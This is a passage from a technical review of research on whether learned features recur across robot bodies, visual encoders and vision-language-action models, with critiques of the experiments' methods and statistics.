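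The best candidate for a shared direction comes from a model of eight quadrupeds. In *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Danesh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how each robot would move, and trained a policy on the predicted movements. The model's internal state has a recurrent part, which carries information from one step to the next, and a second part, which reflects the current observation. Both have access to ten numbers that describe the robot's body.

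The researchers recorded 4,096 states for each robot and plotted the two parts separately using principal component analysis, which preserves directions. The recurrent part formed a separate cluster for each robot, with speed varying smoothly within each cluster. The second part formed one cloud in which the robots were mixed together, with slow states on one side and fast states on the other. The mixed cloud is consistent with all eight robots sharing one speed direction.

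But the model also receives the trunk's velocity as an input, so the common direction may be partly a copy of that input. All eight robots also have twelve joints and the same 48 observations, which makes them much easier to align than a quadruped and a humanoid. Versions trained without the body description also learned to stay upright. Plotting their recurrent states would show whether they still form a cluster for each robot.

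Danesh and colleagues conclude that the second part contains almost no information about the body. They base this partly on its silhouette score of 0.033. For each point, this score compares the average distance a to points from the same robot with the average distance b to points from the nearest other robot:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score of 1 means the groups are widely separated, and 0 means they overlap. Only 9.8% of the variance was between robots.

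A robot can be easy to identify even when the silhouette score is low. Suppose two robots' states vary independently in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and their averages differ by 6 in one dimension. Two states are typically 44.7 apart if they come from the same robot and 45.1 apart if they come from different robots, so the score is only about 0.01. Yet a threshold on that one dimension would identify the robot 99.9% of the time. The second part of the model's state has 1,024 dimensions, so a classifier trained to identify the robot would be a much better test.

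A shared feature in a world model may also be missing from a policy. Danesh and colleagues argue that a robot's dynamics change smoothly with its body, while the best way to control it may change abruptly. They left the Unitree Go1 robot out of training and then tested two policies on it. The policy trained inside the world model walked for an average of 974 out of 1,000 steps, while an ordinary policy given the same body description lasted 602. This fits their argument, but the first policy could also use the world model's memory to adjust to the robot, which may account for some of the difference.

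### Similar bodies and similar gradients

Another way to study sharing is to ask whether two robots need the same changes to a network's weights. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on recorded data from nine quadrupeds, six bipeds and a hexapod. For each robot, they calculated the gradient of the training loss, which determines how the weights should change to improve the policy on that robot's data. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of robots. When the similarity is positive, a small update for one robot also tends to help the other, and when it is negative, the update tends to make the other worse.

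The researchers represented each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, and used the distance between graphs to measure how much two bodies differed. Robots with similar bodies had more similar gradients. The correlation was 0.63 with the IQL learning algorithm and 0.711 with TD3+BC, so body similarity accounted for about 40% to 50% of the variation in gradient similarity between pairs. The reported p-values are tiny, but they seem to have been calculated as if all 120 pairs were independent, even though each robot belongs to 15 of them.

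The method may also account for part of the correlation. Abe and colleagues calculated the distance between bodies using the same joint and foot descriptions that the policy receives as inputs. Robots with similar descriptions therefore give the network similar inputs, which tends to produce similar gradients even before training. Repeating the measurement on a network with random weights would show how much of the correlation depends on learned features.

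Conflicting gradients affected performance when 70% of the data came from early, unskilled stages of training. Sharing a network raised the Unitree Go2 quadruped's score from 13.8 to 52.4 but reduced the Unitree G1 humanoid's from 78.9 to 0.9. With expert data, the G1 scored about 79 with or without sharing. The G1's collapse therefore shows only that joint training can fail when the data are poor, not that humanoids and quadrupeds cannot share a network.

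Abe and colleagues reduced the conflicts by updating the policy on one group of similar robots at a time. Using four groups based on the graph distances raised the average score from 37.6 to 52.0. With four groups chosen by hand (bipeds, quadrupeds, hexapods and bipeds without a torso), the average was 34.5. The number of legs was therefore a poor guide to which robots should learn together, even though it is the most visible division in the cluster plots. The researchers suggest that link lengths, mass distribution and motor placement matter more.

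### When the robot stays the same but its description changes

In GaugeBench, a benchmark by Malladi and colleagues, MetaMorph policies lost more performance when the conventions for describing familiar robots changed than when the robots were new. On 9 to 16 of the 80 familiar robots, depending on the policy, changing the conventions made the policy perform worse than applying no torque at all. The ability to control unfamiliar robots suggests that a policy has learned something that does not depend on one body, but these policies still depended on how the robots were described.

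The researchers then changed the conventions one at a time. They also split the reversal of joint directions into its two effects, on the description of the robot and on the numbers that the policy exchanges with its joints:

| Change | Return retained |
|---|---|
| Zero points of the joints | 97.7% |
| Order of links and joints | 35.8% |
| Joint directions | 3.6% |
| Joint directions, in the description only | 37.6% |
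| Joint directions, in joint readings and torques only | 2.5% |

Two other systems failed in the same way. ModuMorph, a related type of policy, fell from 4,336.5 points to 54.1. In a different simulator, policies for modular robots travelled 1.36 metres on familiar designs and 1.14 metres on new ones, but only 0.01 metres on familiar designs with some joint directions reversed.

These results are evidence against a strong kind of body-independent feature, such as one that represents a leg swinging forwards whichever direction of joint rotation an engineer labelled positive. To compute such a feature, a policy would have to combine each joint reading with the direction of that joint's axis. MetaMorph policies receive information about the axes, and in the full test this information changed consistently with the readings. The policies still failed, so they had apparently learned to interpret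 the readings under one fixed convention. Their success on new robots depended on those robots following the same convention.

The evidence is weaker against the claim that features recur across bodies when those bodies use the same conventions. A policy could calculate trunk speed using a fixed sign convention for the joint readings, then represent that speed the same way for every robot. Reversing some of the signs would corrupt the calculation, even though the speed feature was shared across robots. GaugeBench could not distinguish this policy from one with no shared features.

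Training can remove much of the dependence on joint directions. Malladi and colleagues trained three more policies while randomly reversing joint directions in about half of the episodes. This training lowered the policies' original performance by about 10%, but they retained 80.6% of their return after a reversal. Learning to handle reversed joints apparently did not help them control new robots, where they scored 1,491 compared with 1,490 for the ordinary policies. Comparing the activations of the two sets of policies would show whether this training made features more alike across robots.

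### Does a task representation have to encode the body?

*A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies*, a preprint from July 2026, makes a broader argument against body-independent features. It argues that any continuous representation of a task with enough information for control also contains information that identifies the robot, a result it attributes to a companion theory paper. To avoid this problem, its method passes only a coarse, symbolic state between robots, which specifies the next subgoal.

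The claim is plausible if the representation is the decoder's only source of information about the robot. Two arms need different joint commands to move their grippers to the same place, so the representation would have to indicate which arm the policy is controlling. But if the decoder receives the body description separately, as in the network trained on 817 robots, the task representation does not have to include it.

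A representation may have features shared across robots even if a probe can identify the robot from it. Suppose a network represents only trunk speed, in the same way for every robot. If small robots usually walk at 0.5 metres per second and large ones at 1.5, a probe could often guess the robot's size from the represented speed.

The preprint's experiments do not test the general claim. Six simulated arms had to reach one to four targets in order, and the researchers trained policies on one arm and adapted them to another. With two to four targets, policies given the next target by a plan succeeded in 59.0% of trials, compared with 1.8% for policies that had to infer it. Knowing the next target helped, but this does not show that a continuous representation of progress would depend on the arm.

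Another experiment compared ways of passing information from the plan to the part of the policy that controls the arm. With a learned continuous code, the policy succeeded in only 10.2% of trials with two to four targets. The code was built from eight reference points and carried about three bits, too little to specify the target's position accurately. The most successful version passed the target's offset from the gripper as coordinates, which are also continuous.

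The experiments are better evidence about whether policies discover task progress by themselves. The researchers trained a separate recurrent policy for each arm by imitation, tuning its size and learning rate. On average, these policies reached a single target in 60.6% of trials, but completed a sequence of two in only 0.6%. The simulator gave them the position of every target but not which one was next, though in principle they could have used their memory to keep track. So although task progress has the same meaning for every arm, these policies did not learn to use it. Reinforcement learning might have produced a different result, because the policies could have learned from their own mistakes.

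### The comparison between separately trained policies

All the internal representations and gradients described above come from networks trained on several robots at once. Pan and colleagues have come closest to a direct comparison by probing one humanoid policy and one quadruped policy, but any difference between the two could have come from the random seed rather than the body. Jian and colleagues exchanged modules between robot arms that differed only in which joint, if any, was locked.

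Researchers have already trained policies suited to a much larger comparison. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* and Abe and colleagues both began with a separate policy for each robot, but used these policies to generate data and analysed the features or gradients of the shared network instead. The hundreds of quadruped policies in the first study would be especially useful because the robots' bodies vary gradually. Researchers could compare these policies' activations at matching trunk speeds, orientations and stages of the stride, and test whether the activations become less similar as the bodies do.

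They would also need to train policies from several random seeds for some of the robots, to measure how similar two policies are when the body is the same. If policies for one robot had a similarity of 0.80 and policies for quadrupeds with different leg lengths had 0.78, changing the leg length would have made little difference. If policies for a humanoid and a quadruped had a similarity of only 0.30, the researchers would have to compare that with the score for untrained networks before concluding that training had given the two policies anything in common.

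## Visual features learned from scratch and from pretrained encoders

A visuomotor policy acts from camera images, and its encoder can acquire its features in three ways:

- **From scratch:** the encoder starts with random weights and learns only from the robot's task.
- **Frozen:** the encoder has already learned from other images, often photographs or videos of people, and its weights stay fixed while the rest of the policy learns.
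- **Fine-tuned:** the encoder starts with pretrained weights, and training on the robot's task continues to change them.

A randomly initialized encoder and a pretrained one differ far more than two random initializations do, so agreement between them after training would be better evidence that the task determines the features. The two encoders converge if they represent the same images more similarly after learning the task than at baseline, before either has trained on it. A realistic upper limit for their similarity is that between two encoders trained from scratch with different seeds.

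When a from-scratch encoder is compared with a frozen pretrained one, any convergence would have to come from changes in the from-scratch encoder, because the frozen one cannot change. Two encoders fine-tuned from the same network may stay similar simply because fine-tuning changes them little, so encoders in a test of convergence must start from different pretrained networks if both are fine-tuned.

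### Claims for pretrained encoders

In 2022, several research groups reported that policies learned faster or performed better with a frozen pretrained encoder than with one trained from scratch. One such encoder, R3M, learned from 3,500 hours of video of people interacting with their surroundings. Its training rewarded features that captured the order of the frames and matched written descriptions of the videos, with a penalty that kept most features near zero. VC-1, released in 2023, came out of a search for a single encoder that would suit many kinds of robot task.

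Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, replied that the from-scratch policies in these comparisons had been too weak. They trained a small network of four to six layers from scratch, but shifted the training images by random amounts, a common form of data augmentation. They then compared it with R3M and two other frozen encoders, PVR and MVP. These are some of the success rates for policies that learned by imitation:

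| Task | From scratch | From scratch, shifted images | Best of three frozen encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (simulated hand) | 22.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Relocate (simulated hand) | 16.9% | 51.4% | 47.5% |
| Reach (real arm) | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Pick (real arm) | 25% | 55% | 35% |

The from-scratch policy with shifted images had a higher average than the best frozen encoder on five of the nine imitation tasks, and a lower one on the other four. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison gave pretraining an advantage, because the last column uses whichever of the three encoders did best on each task.

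Hansen and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoders performed worse because they were trained on real-world images, while most of the test tasks were simulated. Fine-tuning on images from the task reduced this problem. They also point out that the tasks did not test policies under new visual conditions, where pretraining might help more.

A recent experiment shows a similar near-tie between from-scratch and frozen encoders, along with a large advantage for fine-tuning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, varied the encoder of a small policy while keeping the part that generates actions fixed. The encoder was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets them exchange information. Its pretrained weights came from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images. The policies attempted 40 simulated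 tasks, 50 times each:

| Encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random weights, trained on the tasks | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 77.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 97.0% |

Pretraining does not guarantee an advantage. Chen and colleagues achieved only 74.5% success with a ResNet-34, a convolutional network pretrained to label photographs. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) found that no pretrained encoder was best on every benchmark, and that on one with unrealistic graphics, DINOv2 did worse than encoders trained on labelled photographs.

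### Equal success with different features

The success rates for the first two encoders in Chen and colleagues' experiment differed by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance over 2,000 attempts. One encoder was trained only on images of the tasks, while the other was never trained on them. A policy's later layers learn to use whatever features the encoder supplies, so policies can reach the same success rate with different features. Two policies that both succeed 78% of the time may also fail on different tasks.

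Features learned in different ways can still contain similar physical information. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, fitted linear probes to features that had been trained on a robot task, and to features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both networks processed the same observations, and the probes were tested on separate episodes. The typical errors were:

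| Task and target | Task-trained features | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Square: position of the gripper | 34 mm | 29 mm |
| Square: position of the object | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Transport: position of the first gripper | 87 mm | 77 mm |
| Transport: position of the second gripper | 57 mm | 61 mm |
| Transport: position of the carried object | 84 mm | 88 mm |

Neither set of features was consistently better, so learning the task was not necessary for locating the gripper or the object. Learning from photographs may not have been necessary either, because an image already contains these positions and a probe on an untrained network might recover them with similar accuracy. An and colleagues do not report that control. They also do not say whether the task-trained encoder for these simulated tasks started from random weights, so the comparison between training from scratch and pretraining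 is only approximate.

The probes also don't show whether two encoders' features have the same geometry. Suppose gripper position p and room lighting l vary independently and by equal amounts. One encoder outputs (3p, l) and the other outputs (p, 3l). A linear probe recovers the gripper's position perfectly from both, but CKA between them is only 0.22, because the first encoder separates images mainly by gripper position and the second mainly by lighting.

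Encoders trained on the same images can also differ in how much physical information they make available. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical video encoders on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker. One learned to reconstruct the video, and the other to predict the features of hidden parts of it. A linear probe recovered the walker's physical state with an average R² of 0.78 from the reconstruction encoder and 0.47 from the prediction encoder.

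Processing images of the same body under the same physics therefore did not make the two encoders equally informative, at least as measured by a linear probe. However, neither encoder had learned to control the walker, and training both on a control task might have made them more similar.

No published study seems to use CKA to compare from-scratch and pretrained encoders after both have learned the same robot task. *RARA* (2026) uses CKA and position probes to compare fine-tuned policies with the pretrained policy they came from. This measures how much of the pretrained policy's structure survives fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether networks with different origins develop similar features.

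Chen and colleagues' policies would suit the missing comparison, because the randomly initialized and DINOv2 encoders have the same design and learned from the same demonstrations. Researchers could show both encoders the same new images and compare them layer by layer. They would need to train the encoder from scratch with several seeds, since Chen and colleagues used only one.

### World models built on different encoders

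The most direct test of convergence between networks with different visual features comes from world models. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks approach a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this in five simulated environments, with tasks that included navigating mazes, pushing an object and manipulating a rope.

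Each model had a frozen encoder and a trainable predictor. From recent images and actions, the predictor learned to predict the encoder's features for the next image. The predictors were six-layer transformers, but their encoders had learned in different ways:

- DINOv2, in four sizes, learned from unlabelled images.
- SigLIP learned to match images with text.
- MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images.
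- ResNet-18 was the only convolutional network.

Li and colleagues compared the predictors' internal states by their nearest neighbours. For each of N situations, they found the k most similar situations according to model A and according to model B, then calculated the average overlap:

overlap = (1/N) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of neighbours of situation i in model A. If situation i has ten neighbours in each model and four of them are the same, the overlap for that situation is 0.4.

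They compared every model with the smallest DINOv2 model after ten rounds of training. Predictors using the other DINOv2 encoders were the most similar to it from early in training. Those using SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it in most environments, while the predictor using ResNet-18 remained dissimilar.

Only the predictors could converge, because the encoders were frozen. Some of the predictors' similarity could still have come from their encoders, which already partly agreed. But Li and colleagues found that after one round of training, the predictors usually overlapped less with each other than the encoders did, and that this overlap often rose again by the tenth round. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders during this time, which is good evidence that learning to predict created some of the agreement. In longer runs of up to 50 rounds, however,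 the overlap sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

The researchers chose the anchor because it planned well, and they describe it as a practical reference rather than an ideal representation. The pattern was similar when they used SigLIP or MAE as the anchor instead, but those encoders are also transformers. The study included only one convolutional encoder, so it cannot show whether models built on convolutional networks would converge with one another on a different structure.

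The ResNet result also has several possible causes. One is that the ResNet model planned poorly in some environments. It succeeded in 26% of trials when pushing an object, compared with 68% to 90% for the other models. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because in one maze the model succeeded in 76% of trials, slightly more than the three larger DINOv2 models. The form of its features may matter more. Li and colleagues left it out of their stitching tests because its output did not fit the patch-based connection between models, so its predictor may have received a less detailed description of each image.

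In those stitching tests, small trained networks translated between the layers of two predictors. All the combinations succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials in the PointMaze environment. In the Wall environment, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP split halfway succeeded in 62% and 64% of trials, but combinations that began with MAE layers succeeded in 2% or fewer. The models therefore shared enough structure for some combinations to work, though the translating networks were nonlinear and may account for part of the success.

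### Comparing features with recorded motion

If physical motion shapes visual features, better policies should have similar features for scenes in which the robot has to move in similar ways. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this without having the policies control a robot. For each recorded episode, they gave a model one image and the written instruction, and averaged its features. They then found the ten other episodes with the most similar features, and the ten in which the robot's hand moved most similarly over the following steps. Their score is the overlap between the two lists, weighted and normalised.

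The score correlated with task success in several families of models:

| Models | Number | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 12 | 0.72 |
| Vision-language models before robot training | 8 | 0.68 |
| World-action models, built on video generators | 6 | 0.72 |
| Policies on real robots | 5 | 0.83 |

For the second group, success means the success of the robot policies that researchers later built from the models. The real-robot result is weaker than it looks because it compares motion over 110 steps, a length that Xie and colleagues describe as exploratory. At seven steps, the length they had chosen in advance, the correlation was 0.43 and not statistically significant. The first group also contains five variants of one system, and without them the 110-step correlation falls to 0.53 (p = 0.11).

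Xie and colleagues scored three world-action models for two-armed robots against recordings of a two-armed robot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.999 with success. As a control, they scored the same models against recordings of a single arm, and the correlation was 0.25. They conclude that the measure responds to the robot's arm configuration.

But with only three models, a score would rank them correctly by chance one time in six. The two sets of recordings also came from different tasks and represented motion differently, as joint positions for the two-armed robot and hand positions for the single arm. By contrast, the 12 vision-language-action models were tested on one type of arm, and recordings of another single arm predicted their success about equally well.

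Even a reliable score of this kind would be indirect evidence of universality, because it compares each model with recorded motion and not with other models. Two models could each match the motion list on one episode in ten, but on different episodes. The scores of the 12 vision-language-action models were low enough to allow this, ranging from 0.017 to 0.036 over seven steps, where near-perfect agreement would score about 1.

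The measure is more informative about what fine-tuning does. Xie and colleagues compared two policies built from the same vision-language model, one with a frozen image encoder and one with a trainable one. The original model scored 0.019, the policy with the trainable encoder scored 0.025, and the policy with the frozen encoder scored 0.014. The frozen-encoder policy also had a 40% lower success rate. In this case, features became more similar to the structure of the robot's motion only when the encoder could change.

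Xie and colleagues also scored 14 frozen image encoders from an earlier study. The score's correlation with policy success was 0.68 when policies learned from very few demonstrations, but 0.24 with the largest number. They suggest that extra data let the rest of the policy compensate for weaker features, which is another reason not to infer that policies with similar success have similar features.

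### Images of different robots

A pretrained encoder could help features recur across bodies if it already represented different robots in the same way. *UniLatent* (2026) tested this with three robot arms that have the same number of joints and similar two-fingered grippers. The researchers trained policies on images of a Franka arm, then ran them on an xArm and a Sawyer without further training. The policies specified the position of the gripper rather than joint angles, so the main difference was how the robots looked. These are the ranges of success rates over three simulated tasks:

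| Encoder | Franka | xArm | Sawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch with the policy | 80–97% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 89–97% | 3–40% | 0–16% |
| DINOv2, trained to align the robots | 89–97% | 65–93% | 51–81% |

For the last row, the researchers rendered about 110,000 pairs of images, one of a Franka and one of the new robot with its gripper in the same pose. They froze one copy of DINOv2 for the new robot's images and trained another copy to give each Franka image the same features that the frozen copy gave the paired image. They trained the policy on the Franka copy's features and then ran it on the frozen copy's.

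Pretraining helped somewhat, but the frozen features were not interchangeable between robots. They may still have had much in common. For example, if DINOv2 merely added a constant to every feature when the xArm was in view, a policy trained on the Franka might fail even though subtracting the constant would make the features match. Researchers could test for such a simple relationship by fitting an affine map between the features of the paired images, as in the stitching experiments, instead of retraining the encoder. The retrained encoder's success does not show whether the frozen features were similar, because it was trained to make the features agree.

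*LACE* (Jang, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to match points on hands, such as the tip of the thumb, between images. The average error was 35 pixels between two human hands and 23 between two images of the robot hand, but 87 between a human hand and the robot hand. The human images came from kitchens and the robot images from a laboratory, so the surroundings may explain some of the difference.

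After Jang and colleagues trained the encoder to match corresponding points, the error between human and robot hands fell to 19 pixels. The robot images came from only one demonstration, which suggests that the pretrained features already contained much of the necessary structure, although the training also used labelled images of human hands.

The gap was much smaller for objects than for hands. Jang and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3 features from human demonstrations and tested them on images of the robot. The probes located the object in 57.9% of the images but the robot's hand in only 3.2%. An object looks much the same whichever hand reaches for it, so features for objects may carry over between bodies more easily than features for the body itself. Aligning the hands made two of the three encoders worse than the original at locating the object, which they found in 40.5% and 45.3%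 of images.

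## Features across vision-language-action architectures

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, start from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. An encoder turns each image into a series of vectors called tokens, and the words of the instruction become tokens too. A large transformer, called the backbone, processes all the tokens, and a further stage produces the actions. Developers then train all or part of the model to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

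VLAs differ mainly in how they produce actions:

- **Action tokens:** OpenVLA treats an action as a sentence of seven words. Its backbone, the language model Llama 2, chooses one of 256 values for each word in turn.
- **Direct regression:** OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with the same backbone, outputs exact numbers for eight time steps at once.
- **A separate action expert:** π0.5 processes images and instructions in its backbone, PaliGemma, and generates 50 actions at a time with a second, smaller transformer that reads from the backbone at every layer.

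The expert in π0.5 uses flow matching. It starts with random numbers a and adjusts them in ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the change v that the network predicts:

a ← a + v(a, observation) / 10

Diffusion models also turn noise into actions step by step. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 have separate action generators of this general kind, while X-VLA generates actions by flow matching in a single transformer.

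### Inherited similarity

The models π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all use PaliGemma, so they may have inherited any feature they share from it. Comparing models with different backbones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because different backbones can have components in common. For example, PaliGemma's image encoder, SigLIP, is also one of OpenVLA's two image encoders.

Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of PaliGemma and π0 and listed the words each neuron makes more likely, to see how much of PaliGemma remains after robot training. The lists showed recognisable themes about as often after robot training as before. When they compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, the main changes were in action tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often in the neurons' lists after fine-tuning.

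In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT on identical images. The cosine similarity of their average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers, but cosine similarity can hide differences between features. Suppose one model's activations are (10, x) and the other's are (10, y), where only x and y change from image to image, and they are unrelated and stay between −0.3 and 0.3. The cosine is still always above 0.998. CKA would be close to 0 because it subtracts the averages first.

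### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues' main experiments covered five VLAs and ACT, a small policy that takes no language input, in more than 420,000 rollouts. In the best-known test, they recorded π0.5's activations while a simulated robot performed task A. They then gave the robot task B in a different scene and, at every time step, replaced the activations in the action expert's last two layers with the recorded ones. The robot followed task A's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%.

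To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of its action with the actions from normal runs of both tasks:

Δ = cos(a_injected, a_A) − cos(a_injected, a_B)

A positive Δ means the action was closer to task A. If Δ was between −0.05 and 0.05, they counted a tie and left it out. The override rate is the share of the remaining comparisons that favoured A. Cosines of 0.90 and 0.40 would therefore count as an override, while 0.90 and 0.87 would be a tie. They also calculated a rate that includes ties, for which any Δ above zero counts:

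| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties made up 60% of the comparisons for X-VLA and 0.3% for π0.5. The two GR00T figures are not directly comparable, because the second uses the direction of the gripper's movement instead of the whole action. SmolVLA's test classified entire episodes and had no ties. The same injection had no effect on ACT, so ACT provides no evidence either way.

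The gap between π0.5 and SmolVLA is smaller than it looks, because SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two interventions. Injecting into the action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into the vision-language backbone gave 25.6%. Only the action-expert test resembles the one on π0.5. Even there, the researchers replaced the full output of each chosen layer in π0.5, but in SmolVLA they replaced only what one part of the layer adds, so the rest of the original activations passed through. They attribute SmolVLA's resistance to how it interleaves the expert with the backbone, but the weaker intervention could also explain it.

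As a control, they injected random activations of the same size into π0.5. The override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the content of the recording mattered in the main test. The overall rates for SmolVLA and GR00T were therefore not far above what disruption alone might produce.

The 99.6% figure is weak evidence about π0.5's features, because overwriting the last two layers leaves almost nothing for the live observation to influence. When Grant and colleagues also reused the random numbers from the recorded run, the output matched the recorded action exactly. Any network would behave this way if its final activations were replaced, whatever features it had used to compute them.

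They conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. On a physical UR10e arm, they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres and injected the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. But the recording would send the arm there even if the policy had originally found the object by sight. Without injection, the policy reached the displaced object.

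### The same instruction in different forms

Grant and colleagues report that a linear probe could identify the type of instruction (correct, empty or negated, for example) with over 99% accuracy in the late layers of every VLA. However, their detailed results include this figure only for π0.5. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, they give similar results for identifying the task instead. Because the instruction is an input, a probe could probably tell an empty instruction from a full sentence even in an untrained network, so decoding the instruction type is weak evidence of a shared learned feature.

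The models also depended on the instruction to very different degrees. These are the success rates on a set of tasks in which the scene often makes the goal clear:

| Model | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% |

On tasks where the same scene allows several goals, an empty instruction reduced success to 12% or less in the four models with reported results, so these models did use the instruction on these tasks.

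A second experiment gives better evidence about how each model represents the goal. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words, then edited one layer of the backbone to make its activations more like those under the real instruction:

| Model | Filler words | Filler words with edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 96% |
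| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 100% |

Adding one direction to all the instruction tokens worked in π0.5 but failed in all 150 attempts in SmolVLA, which needed a different change at each token. In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the image tokens, because the encoder mixes the instruction into them. Random edits of the same size had little effect in any of the four models where the edit worked.

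These four models therefore contain the same kind of information and use it for the same purpose, but arrange it differently, as the weak form of universality predicts. The experiment doesn't show why the arrangements differ, because the models differ in both their backbones and how they generate actions.

### Sparse autoencoders and concept labels

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a layer's activations as 64 active features from a large dictionary. To test whether an SAE preserved what the policy needed, they replaced the activations with its reconstruction and let the robot continue. They either reconstructed each action token separately or averaged the tokens first and gave them all the same reconstruction. The average success rates were:

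| Model | No SAE | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

The result may mean that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT store different information at different points in an action sequence, while the other three models store much the same information throughout. But it also depends on how the researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model. When they kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with averaged tokens rose from 0% to 73.3% in one test condition. The original activations still contained the details that averaging had removed. The researchers did not try this on π0.5.

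The researchers found features for 79 named concepts, such as "open" and "bowl", and the lists of concepts found in different models overlapped heavily. The features themselves may still differ, because the method looks for features that are more active in tasks involving a given concept, and it will return a best candidate for "bowl" in almost any model. One model's candidate might respond to the sight of a bowl, and another's to the part of the table where bowls usually stand.

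Each SAE also has its own dictionary, which may work only in the setting where it was trained. An SAE trained on X-VLA's first layer explained 99% of the variation in activations on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, but only 34% in simulations of a different arm, the WidowX. SAEs trained on the middle layers explained none of the variation in the WidowX simulations.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied one method to both OpenVLA and π0.5. They looked for features whose activity changed at key moments in the robot's movement, such as a grasp or release, and switched them off one at a time. In OpenVLA's last layer, this reduced average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. In π0.5's backbone, success stayed within three percentage points of its original level, but in the action expert it fell from 96.4% to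 between 0% and 15.2%.

The two parts of π0.5 therefore differed from each other more than either differed from OpenVLA. A comparison between VLAs can give very different answers unless the researcher first decides which layers correspond. Jin and colleagues had little choice of layer in OpenVLA, because inserting an SAE into any of the earlier layers they tried stopped the robot from completing its tasks, even when they switched off no features. They suggest that small errors from the SAE push OpenVLA's action tokens into the wrong bins.

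### Absent or differently coded?

Linear probes suggest another difference between π0.5 and OpenVLA. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues report in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (ICML 2026) that a linear method easily recovered action-related features from π0.5 but separated them poorly in OpenVLA. They also used small linear changes to steer π0.5 while it continued to respond to its surroundings.

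OpenVLA may have the features even if a linear probe fails to find them. Suppose a network represents the gripper's angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. If θ varies evenly over a full turn, a linear probe for θ reaches an R² of only 0.61, although the two coordinates determine the angle exactly. OpenVLA predicts separate bins instead of a continuous quantity, so it may be less likely to arrange values along a straight line.

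Some evidence also suggests that OpenVLA encodes related information linearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes decoded object positions, actions and other states from most of OpenVLA's layers with over 90% accuracy. The two sets of probes may have had different targets, which would explain the disagreement.

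Researchers could fit a small nonlinear probe to OpenVLA, with the same probe on an untrained network as a control. They could also repeat the linear test on OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone as OpenVLA. If the features were easy to recover there, the form of the output would be a more likely cause than the backbone.

### Speed and direction in two models

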